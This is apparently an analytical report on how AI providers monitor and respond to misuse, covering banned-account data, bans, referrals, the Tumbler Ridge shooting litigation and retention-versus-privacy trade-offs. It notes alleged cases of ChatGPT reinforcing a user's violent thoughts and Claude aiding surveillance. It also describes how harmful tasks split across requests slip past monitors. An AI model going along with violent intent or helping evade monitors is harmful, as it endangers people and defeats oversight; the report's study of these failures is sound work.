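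In the same publication, OpenAI describes a romance-scam network in which a user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Cases like this are easier to confirm and publish. Someone who never writes reports with the model, or who writes them with another company's product, is less likely to appear among the published cases. These examples therefore probably exaggerate how often misusers reveal themselves.

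### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases can't show which kinds of misuse are most common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations.

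Most of the activity came early in an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one system to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

However, Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques, so the 832 accounts aren't a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts. Malware leaves detailed evidence in a transcript because it is code, so people who write it may be easier to catch and classify. Suppose that 1,000 accounts are used to write malware and another 1,000 for other kinds of attack. If the study includes 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, malware accounts will make up 400 of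 the 600 accounts in the study, or 67%, even though they are only half of the accounts used for attacks.

The change over time has the same problem. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They interpret this as a sign that AI-enabled attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share would rise by the same amount if the number of accounts in the study with at least a medium score stayed constant and the number with lower scores fell by 61%. The scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers, so improving the classifiers could raise the scores even if attackers behaved as before.

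Even so, some evidence suggests a real shift in techniques. Looking up accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This fits attackers doing more work inside networks, but a change in what Anthropic detects could also explain it.

Counting the techniques an account uses doesn't identify the most dangerous accounts. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The espionage group stood out because it connected the steps so that Claude could carry out most of an attack without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no category for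 this, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing separate signals for it.

Anthropic had banned every account in the study, so the weak correlation shows only that the number of techniques does little to separate serious attackers from minor ones. The number may still help a monitor separate attackers from honest users, most of whom presumably use few of these techniques or none. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same analysis on accounts it hasn't banned, including those of professional security testers.

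### What providers can't count

The case reports have an even stronger selection effect. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. Readers can use the reports to learn what a campaign can look like and to test whether a monitor would catch something similar. They can't use them to estimate how common such campaigns are, because Anthropic doesn't report how many investigations it opened, how many ended without a finding or how many bans it reversed.

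Anthropic gives one rough denominator. In a search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. Someone who read only the published biology cases might easily think most of these users were doing dangerous work.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in this period apart from one distillation campaign. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, and there is some evidence for this. One researcher planning bird flu experiments used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the others. But Anthropic would have found the same thing if some users of the strongest models had hidden their purpose well enough to avoid detection.

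Providers also have an interest in what they publish. A report about a campaign the provider stopped is good publicity, and accusations of distillation are made against commercial rivals. But Anthropic has published unflattering details, including a case in which Claude helped with state surveillance across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The selection of cases is probably a bigger problem than the accuracy of any one report.

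Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Members of Congress described the espionage campaign in their opening statements at the December hearing, and SANS discussed it afterwards, but both relied on Anthropic's account. SANS repeated the original request rate, which Anthropic had corrected a month earlier. Independent evidence would have to come from someone with other data, such as a victim or another platform. OpenAI had such evidence in the Chinese case, because the user's reports described a fake obituary of a dissident that journalists had already covered in 2023.

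A provider can use outside tips to estimate how many campaigns it misses. Suppose its own monitoring finds 60 influence operations in a year. Researchers and other companies independently report ten operations on its service, six of which it had already found. If the ten are representative, the monitoring catches about 60% of operations, so there were about 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total, and it missed about 40. But with only ten tips, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 230.

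To make this estimate, a provider has to record every valid tip, including tips about accounts it had already banned. Anthropic's figure of two tips across nine influence operations isn't enough, because both tips led to new discoveries and the nine operations are a selection. Tips may also be unrepresentative. Most would probably come from people who study public posts, so a provider would learn little from the estimate about campaigns that leave no public trace, such as espionage.

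## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

Once reviewers have confirmed a flag, the provider still has to choose a response. The mildest responses change only the next answer. The most severe is a referral, which is a report about the user to the police or another authority. As with alarm thresholds, a response that is harder to reverse needs stronger evidence. A reasonable standard for each response might look like this:

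| Response | Evidence it needs | Can the provider undo it? | How the user can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answer | A weak warning sign | Yes, in the next answer | By explaining the purpose, if the user notices |
| Warning | A request that clearly breaks a rule | Yes, by deleting the record of it | By asking for a correction |
| Temporary suspension | A clear violation, or several lesser ones | Access returns, but the lost time doesn't | An appeal may come too late to restore access, but can clear the record |
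| Ban | A serious violation that a person has confirmed in context | Mostly, though work and money may be lost | By appealing to the provider |
| Notice to a parent | Signs of danger that a person has confirmed | No | Only afterwards |
| Referral to the police | A credible risk of serious harm to someone | No | Only with the police or in court |

The provider's first response can depend on how serious the misuse is. If someone is using an agent to shut down a hospital's systems, the provider should stop the agent at once and probably call the police. A ticket tout who uses an agent to buy tickets for resale may deserve a ban, but probably not a police visit.

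### Cautious answers, warnings and suspensions

A provider can respond to weak evidence without restricting the account, as OpenAI does when safety summaries lead ChatGPT to answer more carefully. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company announced further limits of this kind in October 2026. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. A crime novelist whose chat is ended can start another, but so can someone with a real plan, so the provider should record why the chat ended.

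Warnings and short suspensions come next. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI combined them in November 2026 for people who try to get sexual material about children. ChatGPT, which already blocked such requests, now also shows a warning, directs the user to specialised support and suspends the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to permanent removal. OpenAI wrote the warnings with two child-protection organisations and the researcher Joel Scanlan, who independently evaluated a trial of them.

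A warning may be enough to stop someone who acted on impulse and didn't expect anyone to notice. But like a ban, it alerts a determined attacker, so a provider still investigating a campaign may have good reason to hold off.

A 24-hour suspension will often end before anyone has reviewed an appeal, but it stays on the user's record, so a wrongful suspension brings the user closer to a permanent ban. Suppose that a content moderator who often writes about child abuse has a 2% chance of a wrongful suspension each month, and that two suspensions lead to a ban. If the errors are independent, the chance of a ban within two years is about 8%. A provider can reduce this risk by letting old suspensions expire and by having a person check the first suspension before it counts towards a ban.

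### Bans

When OpenAI finds that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. OpenAI said in April 2026 that this may include closing the user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones. The company has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist in violence.

Banning someone who uses an agent is more complicated than banning someone who only chats. The agent may be in the middle of a task, have more tasks scheduled, or hold keys to other services. The provider has to stop the tasks and cut off the agent's access to the keys, or the misuse could continue after the ban. But if the flag was wrong, an abrupt stop can do damage, for example by leaving a company's server migration half finished. If the next step is harmless, it may be better to let the agent reach a safe stopping point first.

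A ban also prevents the provider from seeing what the user does next. That matters little for fake reviews, since the purpose of the ban was to stop the provider's tools from producing them. But if the user may be about to hurt someone, a ban without a referral is a weaker response than it seems, because the danger remains and the provider can no longer watch for signs that it is growing.

### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

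OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but can't read the conversations. In rare cases, when automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message and push notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the notices to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

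A parent who is notified can do things that a provider can't, such as lock up a gun, find a doctor or ask the teenager what is wrong. But the provider can't take back a notice, and some teenagers were writing about a parent who is a danger to them. A reviewer should therefore look for signs of abuse at home before sending one. Notices also reach only families who have linked their accounts.

OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. Because the user chooses this person in advance, a mistaken notice intrudes less than one sent to a parent or the police. This seems better suited to distress than to deliberate misuse, since someone planning a crime has little reason to sign up.

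### Appeals

OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions and says it reviews the appeals "to confirm the outcome". A useful appeal must also be able to change the outcome and restore access in practice. The doctoral student mentioned earlier reported still waiting for access to be restored.

To argue against a ban, users need to know roughly what the provider thinks they did. A recruiter banned after pasting in résumés couldn't guess what went wrong from the label "cyber abuse". The provider can identify the conversation and the rule without explaining how the monitor works. It should also accept evidence from outside the transcript, such as a contract that permits a security test, and assign the appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

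The share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how many bans are wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 100 users appeal and 30 succeed. At least 3% of the bans were wrong, but the 900 users who didn't appeal may have included honest people who gave up and attackers who opened new accounts. To estimate the true rate, the provider has to review a random sample of the unappealed bans.

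Referrals are harder to correct because users may never learn about them. Canada's proposed online safety law, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would forbid social media companies from mentioning a police report when they tell a user what they did about flagged content. Secrecy makes sense because a suspect who knows about a report might destroy evidence or act sooner. But the provider then has to look for mistakes before it makes the referral. One way is to have a second reviewer make the best case for a harmless reading.

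### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known dispute over a provider's response is about a user whom OpenAI banned but did not report to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees reviewed her posts before the ban.

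On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

In this case, the user was talking to a chatbot, not misusing an agent. There was no tool call for a monitor to block, and she could carry out the attack without ChatGPT, so refusing to answer or closing her account could do little to stop it. But a provider of agents would face the same decision if a monitor found signs that a user meant to hurt someone.

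Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had considered a referral in June 2025 but had not found "credible and imminent planning". He wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and would refer the same account if it were discovered now. The letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system for detecting people who return after a ban.

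O'Leary said only that the work with the experts happened "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. If OpenAI changed them before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. The letter doesn't mention any review of those accounts. A provider that lowers its threshold for referrals should go back over its recent borderline cases, starting with those in which a reviewer had wanted to call the police.

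The letter promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds for flagging violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" and points out that the company's post on community safety, published a few days later, doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

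An apology doesn't amount to an admission of legal liability, as a Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, emphasises. Much of what people say about the case is still only an allegation:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police | Admitted |
| The user had a second account that OpenAI failed to notice | Admitted |
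| Two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | Alleged by the plaintiffs |
| Company leaders rejected advice to call the police | Alleged. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision |
| ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the user's violent thoughts | Alleged by the plaintiffs |
| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | Alleged by British Columbia |
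| What the user and ChatGPT wrote to each other | Not public |

### The lawsuits

Victims and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Another 30 plaintiffs joined them in September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include students and school staff who say that experiencing the attack harmed them psychologically. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

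The province sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. It is asking the court to make OpenAI pay public costs that resulted from the shooting and improve how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had also refused to give the province the shooter's chats.

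The plaintiffs make two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI was negligent because it detected the danger and didn't report it. The second is that ChatGPT, and GPT-4o in particular, was a defective product because its design led it to go along with violent thoughts. A referral would have addressed only the first argument.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, since they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death would leave some families with very little compensation.

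By mid-November there were 41 suits, including one from the school district. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. The free-speech argument seems to fit the claim about ChatGPT's answers better than the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, because a report to the police would not have restricted what the chatbot could say. OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of the messages sealed.

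Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable. If she described an explicit plan to attack the school, not reporting it would be very hard to defend. If she wrote violent fiction, or expressed anger without a plan, the decision not to report her might look reasonable, even though it turned out terribly.

### When OpenAI refers someone to the police

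OpenAI published its referral criteria in April 2026. It investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the risk. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. The user doesn't have to mention the target, means and timing for a case to qualify, because someone with a real plan may leave some of them out. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

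The wording of the main threshold has barely changed. In February, BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that OpenAI referred cases with an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The difference must therefore be mostly in how reviewers apply the threshold, which the published criteria barely explain.

The word "imminent" is hard to apply. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even someone who knew the date could hardly have called it imminent in June 2025. Yet OpenAI says it would refer the account under its current criteria. Either "imminent" now covers dangers months away, or the conversations contained signs that an attack could come sooner. A provider that wants its reviewers to decide consistently should give them worked examples, including serious threats with no known date.

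On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or about two a day. It claimed that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company didn't give:

- the countries or agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a particular person
- how many led to arrests or charges
- the figure for any earlier quarter
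- the number of users or conversations behind the total

Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria have increased referrals. The total also doesn't show how many people the police contacted for no good reason, or how many dangerous users OpenAI reviewed and decided not to report. A provider could only estimate how many dangerous users it had decided not to report, but it could at least ask the police what they found in the cases it referred and count those in which they saw no threat.

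OpenAI reports child abuse material far more often than it makes referrals over violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals over violence. US law requires reports of child abuse material, and an image can itself be the crime, whereas a referral over violence usually depends on predicting what someone will do, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI neglects violence. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, when abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send NCMEC an additional report for priority handling.

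OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals help. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

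He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the dates are right, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral belongs to the second quarter and isn't one of the 200.

The published facts don't show whether the case saved a child's life or put a man in custody over words he never meant to act on. Either way, the lawyer's objection is a good one if it is accurate. "I would do it tonight" could be a confession or a line in a story the man had asked the chatbot to continue, and the chatbot's replies would help show which. A referral should include both sides of the relevant conversation and anything the reviewers found that points to a harmless explanation.

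OpenAI has promised a public report on community safety every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has committed to including relevant data but hasn't said which measurements it will publish, so it's unclear whether the reports will fill these gaps.

### Should providers have a duty to warn?

The case for a duty to report is that a provider may be the only one who knows that someone is planning to kill, and calling the police takes almost no effort. British Columbia says in its complaint, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The police can also check things that a provider can't, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened anyone before. An ambiguous conversation may become alarming once an officer knows these things.

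Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may win the legal argument, but it doesn't settle whether the law should treat OpenAI like a therapist. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding what to do, whereas a reviewer usually has only a transcript from a stranger.

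The comparison is also a reason to avoid a broad duty, because therapy depends on people being able to speak freely. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling anyone else. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing, and then nobody can direct them to help. It is unclear how many people this would deter. The effect probably depends on how often providers report people who only needed support, and on whether users understand the rules.

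Police visits carry risks. OpenAI has warned that officers might investigate people who have broken no law, and Van Dort adds that a startling visit can escalate into serious harm. Even a provider with good reviewers would send the police to many harmless people, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that a provider bans 5,000 users a year over violent conversations, and five of them would go on to attack someone. If the provider reports all 5,000, the police contact 999 harmless people for each attacker. If experts select 200 users to report, including four of the five attackers, the police contact 49 harmless people for each attacker, and one attacker goes unreported.

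Some people would accept 49 mistaken visits to prevent a killing. Whether the visits are justified depends partly on what happens during them and whether they prevent attacks. A conversation with a trained officer and a mental health worker harms an innocent person much less than 54 days in jail. The invented figures are based on the assumption that police contact would stop each attacker, but nobody has shown that a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February.

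*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) objects to lower reporting thresholds more generally. Companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so a rule for chatbots might spread to almost everything people write. Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and the number of reports they make, and would judge them by whether they followed a sound process. He concedes that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her.

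Liability may also punish the companies that try hardest to detect misuse. 정 writes that a provider that looks for dangerous conversations can end up with a heavier responsibility than one that doesn't look. If a flag creates a duty and a missed threat doesn't, the easiest way to avoid lawsuits is to flag less. Reporting too much is also risky, because Korean law has no general duty to report plans for violent crime, and a company that hands over conversations voluntarily may face a dispute under privacy law.

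One remedy is to protect companies that follow a reasonable process, even when a decision turns out badly, but hold them responsible if they ignore their own rules or avoid looking for misuse. The record of each decision would then be important. 정 advises companies to settle in advance who decides and how to weigh the specificity of a threat, its target and its timing. 정 also advises them to keep the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can change afterwards. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the record would show whether any reviewers recommended a referral and, if they were overruled, why.

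Van Dort proposes requiring providers to send serious threats to an outside tipline, where experts would decide whether the police need to know. This could make decisions more consistent and relieve companies of some liability. But Van Dort would have providers report what their algorithms flag, and in the earlier example a monitor produced about 14,700 false flags from a million conversations. The tipline could work only if providers filtered out most false alarms first. It would also give another organisation access to many private conversations.

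### The law in Canada and the United States

Neither the United States nor Canada has a general law requiring providers to report threats of violence. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a conversation to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's privacy law also allows disclosure in emergencies. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no law in either country by staying silent, but a court could still find the company negligent in the lawsuits.

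US law does require a provider that knows about child abuse material to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, though the provider doesn't have to search for it. A large provider that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further on violence, requiring online platforms to tell the authorities promptly when they find signs of a serious threat to life or safety.

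Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Parliament had not passed it by October, when the government tabled a statement on its effects on constitutional rights. That statement, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to publish guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is broader than OpenAI's criteria because the risk doesn't have to be imminent, but the commission could narrow it. The commission would also have to consider privacy and free expression when it wrote the guidelines. The guidelines wouldn't by themselves create a clear legal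 duty, because they would describe when a service "should" notify the police, but a court might use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

Chatbot services would have a firmer duty when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone. They would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. This might help someone who speaks openly about a plan, but it would do nothing about a harmful task split into innocent requests, because the user never expresses the intention.

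The bill might not cover some agents. It defines a chatbot service as one that the public can reach through a website or application and that can simulate a sustained human relationship. ChatGPT probably fits this definition, but a coding agent that a company runs on its own systems may not. Like the US rule on child abuse material, the bill doesn't require services to search for harmful content, so they keep most of their incentive not to look for it.

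Bill C-34 would make referrals more transparent. According to *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, every regulated service would have to disclose how it escalates serious risks to the police and how often it does so. That would provide some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure of 200. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the worst offences could reach $20 million or 5%, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

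American proposals concentrate on children and people in crisis. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would require a parent's consent before a minor opens a chatbot account and give parents tools to monitor their children's use. Those tools could let parents see more than OpenAI's current controls do. The GUARD Act would require age checks and keep minors off companion chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require companion chatbots to respond when users credibly say they intend to harm themselves or others, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

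A coalition of state and local prosecutors has also urged AI companies to voluntarily expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (3 December 2026). If the Tumbler Ridge suits survive OpenAI's motion to dismiss, the California court may have to decide, before any legislature does, whether a provider has a duty to warn.

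## Protecting privacy while monitoring

A provider can connect the ticket tout's requests only if it still has a record of the first one when the last arrives. Suppose the tout makes three requests, 20 days apart. A provider that deletes its records after 30 days never holds more than two of them at once, while one that keeps records for 55 days will have all three. If the requests come 60 days apart, neither provider ever holds more than one.

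Other ways to widen detection also require more data. A provider has to compare requests from different users, and often their payment and network details, to find a campaign spread over several accounts. It has to ask people who they are to make extra accounts harder to open. Its staff have to read some conversations to correct the monitor's mistakes. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, about 206 reached a human reviewer, and 147 of those were harmless. Those 147 are a tiny share of the traffic, but at that rate reviewers would read nearly 54,000 harmless conversations a year.

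### How long providers keep conversations

Businesses usually access a model through an API, which connects it to their own software. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy sets a 55-day period for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tool for developers. Google uses these records only to enforce its rules, not to train models, and authorised employees may read what its systems flag.

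Approved OpenAI customers can have zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and stops some features from saving it. OpenAI's interface for hosted agents isn't eligible, because it stores the agents' data until the customer deletes it. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair but also warns any customer who is misusing the models.

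In June 2026, Anthropic went further and began requiring 30 days' retention on every platform for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it calls covered models because their abilities make misuse riskier. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that show up only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns or hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

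Businesses objected to the data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers couldn't adopt them. Less than three months after introducing the requirement, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it could offer a replacement. It announced this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, where it still maintains that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not sufficient. By its own reasoning, Anthropic accepted weaker detection in the meantime.

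| | Consumers | Businesses by default | Zero-retention customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps chats, with no zero-retention option | Up to 30 days for most API content | No content after the request, with the exceptions above |
| Anthropic | Keeps chats | At least 30 days for covered models | Available on older models, and for now on Fable models |
| Google | Separate rules for the Gemini app | 55 days for the Gemini API and AI Studio | No such option in this policy |

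### Monitoring when the provider stores nothing

Even with zero retention, a monitor can read each request while the model handles it. The request often contains the whole conversation, because the provider keeps no copy and the customer's software has to resend the earlier messages. A monitor can therefore still detect gradual escalation, or a harmful task split up within one conversation, but it cannot connect separate conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction individually.

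The provider can also keep data that contains no content, such as payment details, the timing of requests and the amount of use. It could even run a simple stateful monitor, because the fading risk score described earlier needs only one number and one date per account. The score would catch a tout who works quickly but miss click fraud, and reviewers would have no text to check when it flagged an account.

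Richer records may themselves count as content. Even a short list showing that someone has obtained a page watcher and a form filler reveals what they asked for. Software can often reconstruct much of a short text from the numbers in its embedding. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. A provider that promises zero retention should therefore specify whether it keeps scores, summaries or embeddings.

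### Records that the provider can't read

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to keep the records without being able to read them. OpenAI began introducing its version, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes how it works for zero-retention customers:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for closer analysis, or a sampling rule selects it.
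2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they have to stay for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy.
4. If automated analysis finds a risk, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert.

The customer receives the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal against a decision.

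The selection in the first step limits what the system can find. If a harmful task consists of steps that each look harmless, the classifier may refer none of them, and the record will contain only those selected by sampling. If 5% of requests are sampled at random, the chance that the record contains at least two of the tout's three requests is 0.7%. Raising that chance to 50% would require sampling half of all requests. The system's ability to find such tasks therefore depends heavily on the actual sampling rate and on how readily the classifier refers ambiguous requests.

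Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Customers can store the data in their own cloud under their own encryption keys. Flags go directly to the customer's staff for review, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Those companies have security teams that can investigate a flag, but many smaller companies don't.

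This arrangement works much better when the customer is the victim than when the customer is the culprit. When extortionists used a company's stolen key for three weeks, the company's own staff would have been best placed to notice that none of them had done the work. But the app studio that ran thousands of fake dating profiles would have received the flags about its own fraud. OpenAI could act on an alert's category and severity, but it couldn't tell from them whether a customer was running a scam or training a scam detector. Both companies limit their schemes to eligible customers, so their checks before admitting a customer are part of the protection.

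Both companies want to detect coordination between accounts, but neither explained in its announcement whether a monitor can compare records that different customers hold under different keys. If it can't, it couldn't link the records of a tout who works through five businesses' accounts.

One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. With remote attestation, the hardware also issues a signed statement of which program it is running, which customers can check before sending data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests using these techniques for safety checks, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because monitors need frequent changes, and customers have to decide whether to trust each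 new version.

### Clio

Most customers don't have a sealed system of this kind, so it also matters how much a provider's staff see of the conversations it can read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It has five stages:

1. For each conversation, a model answers questions such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
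2. A standard method called k-means clusters the conversations by the embeddings of one of these answers.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by features such as language or how often Claude refused.

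Four measures protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of the answers about individual conversations and out of the cluster summaries. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, another model audits the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. "Private" includes anything that would identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

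Tamkin and colleagues couldn't offer a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much a result can depend on any one person, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. Instead, they checked for leaks. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. This is encouraging, but there were fewer clusters than conversations. If there were 100 clusters, for example, finding no leaks would only show that the true share of clusters with leaks was probably below about 3%. The safeguards also rely on similar models, so a private detail that one of them fails to recognise could get past the others too.

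Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price analysing a million conversations a day would cost a provider about $490 a day. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing.

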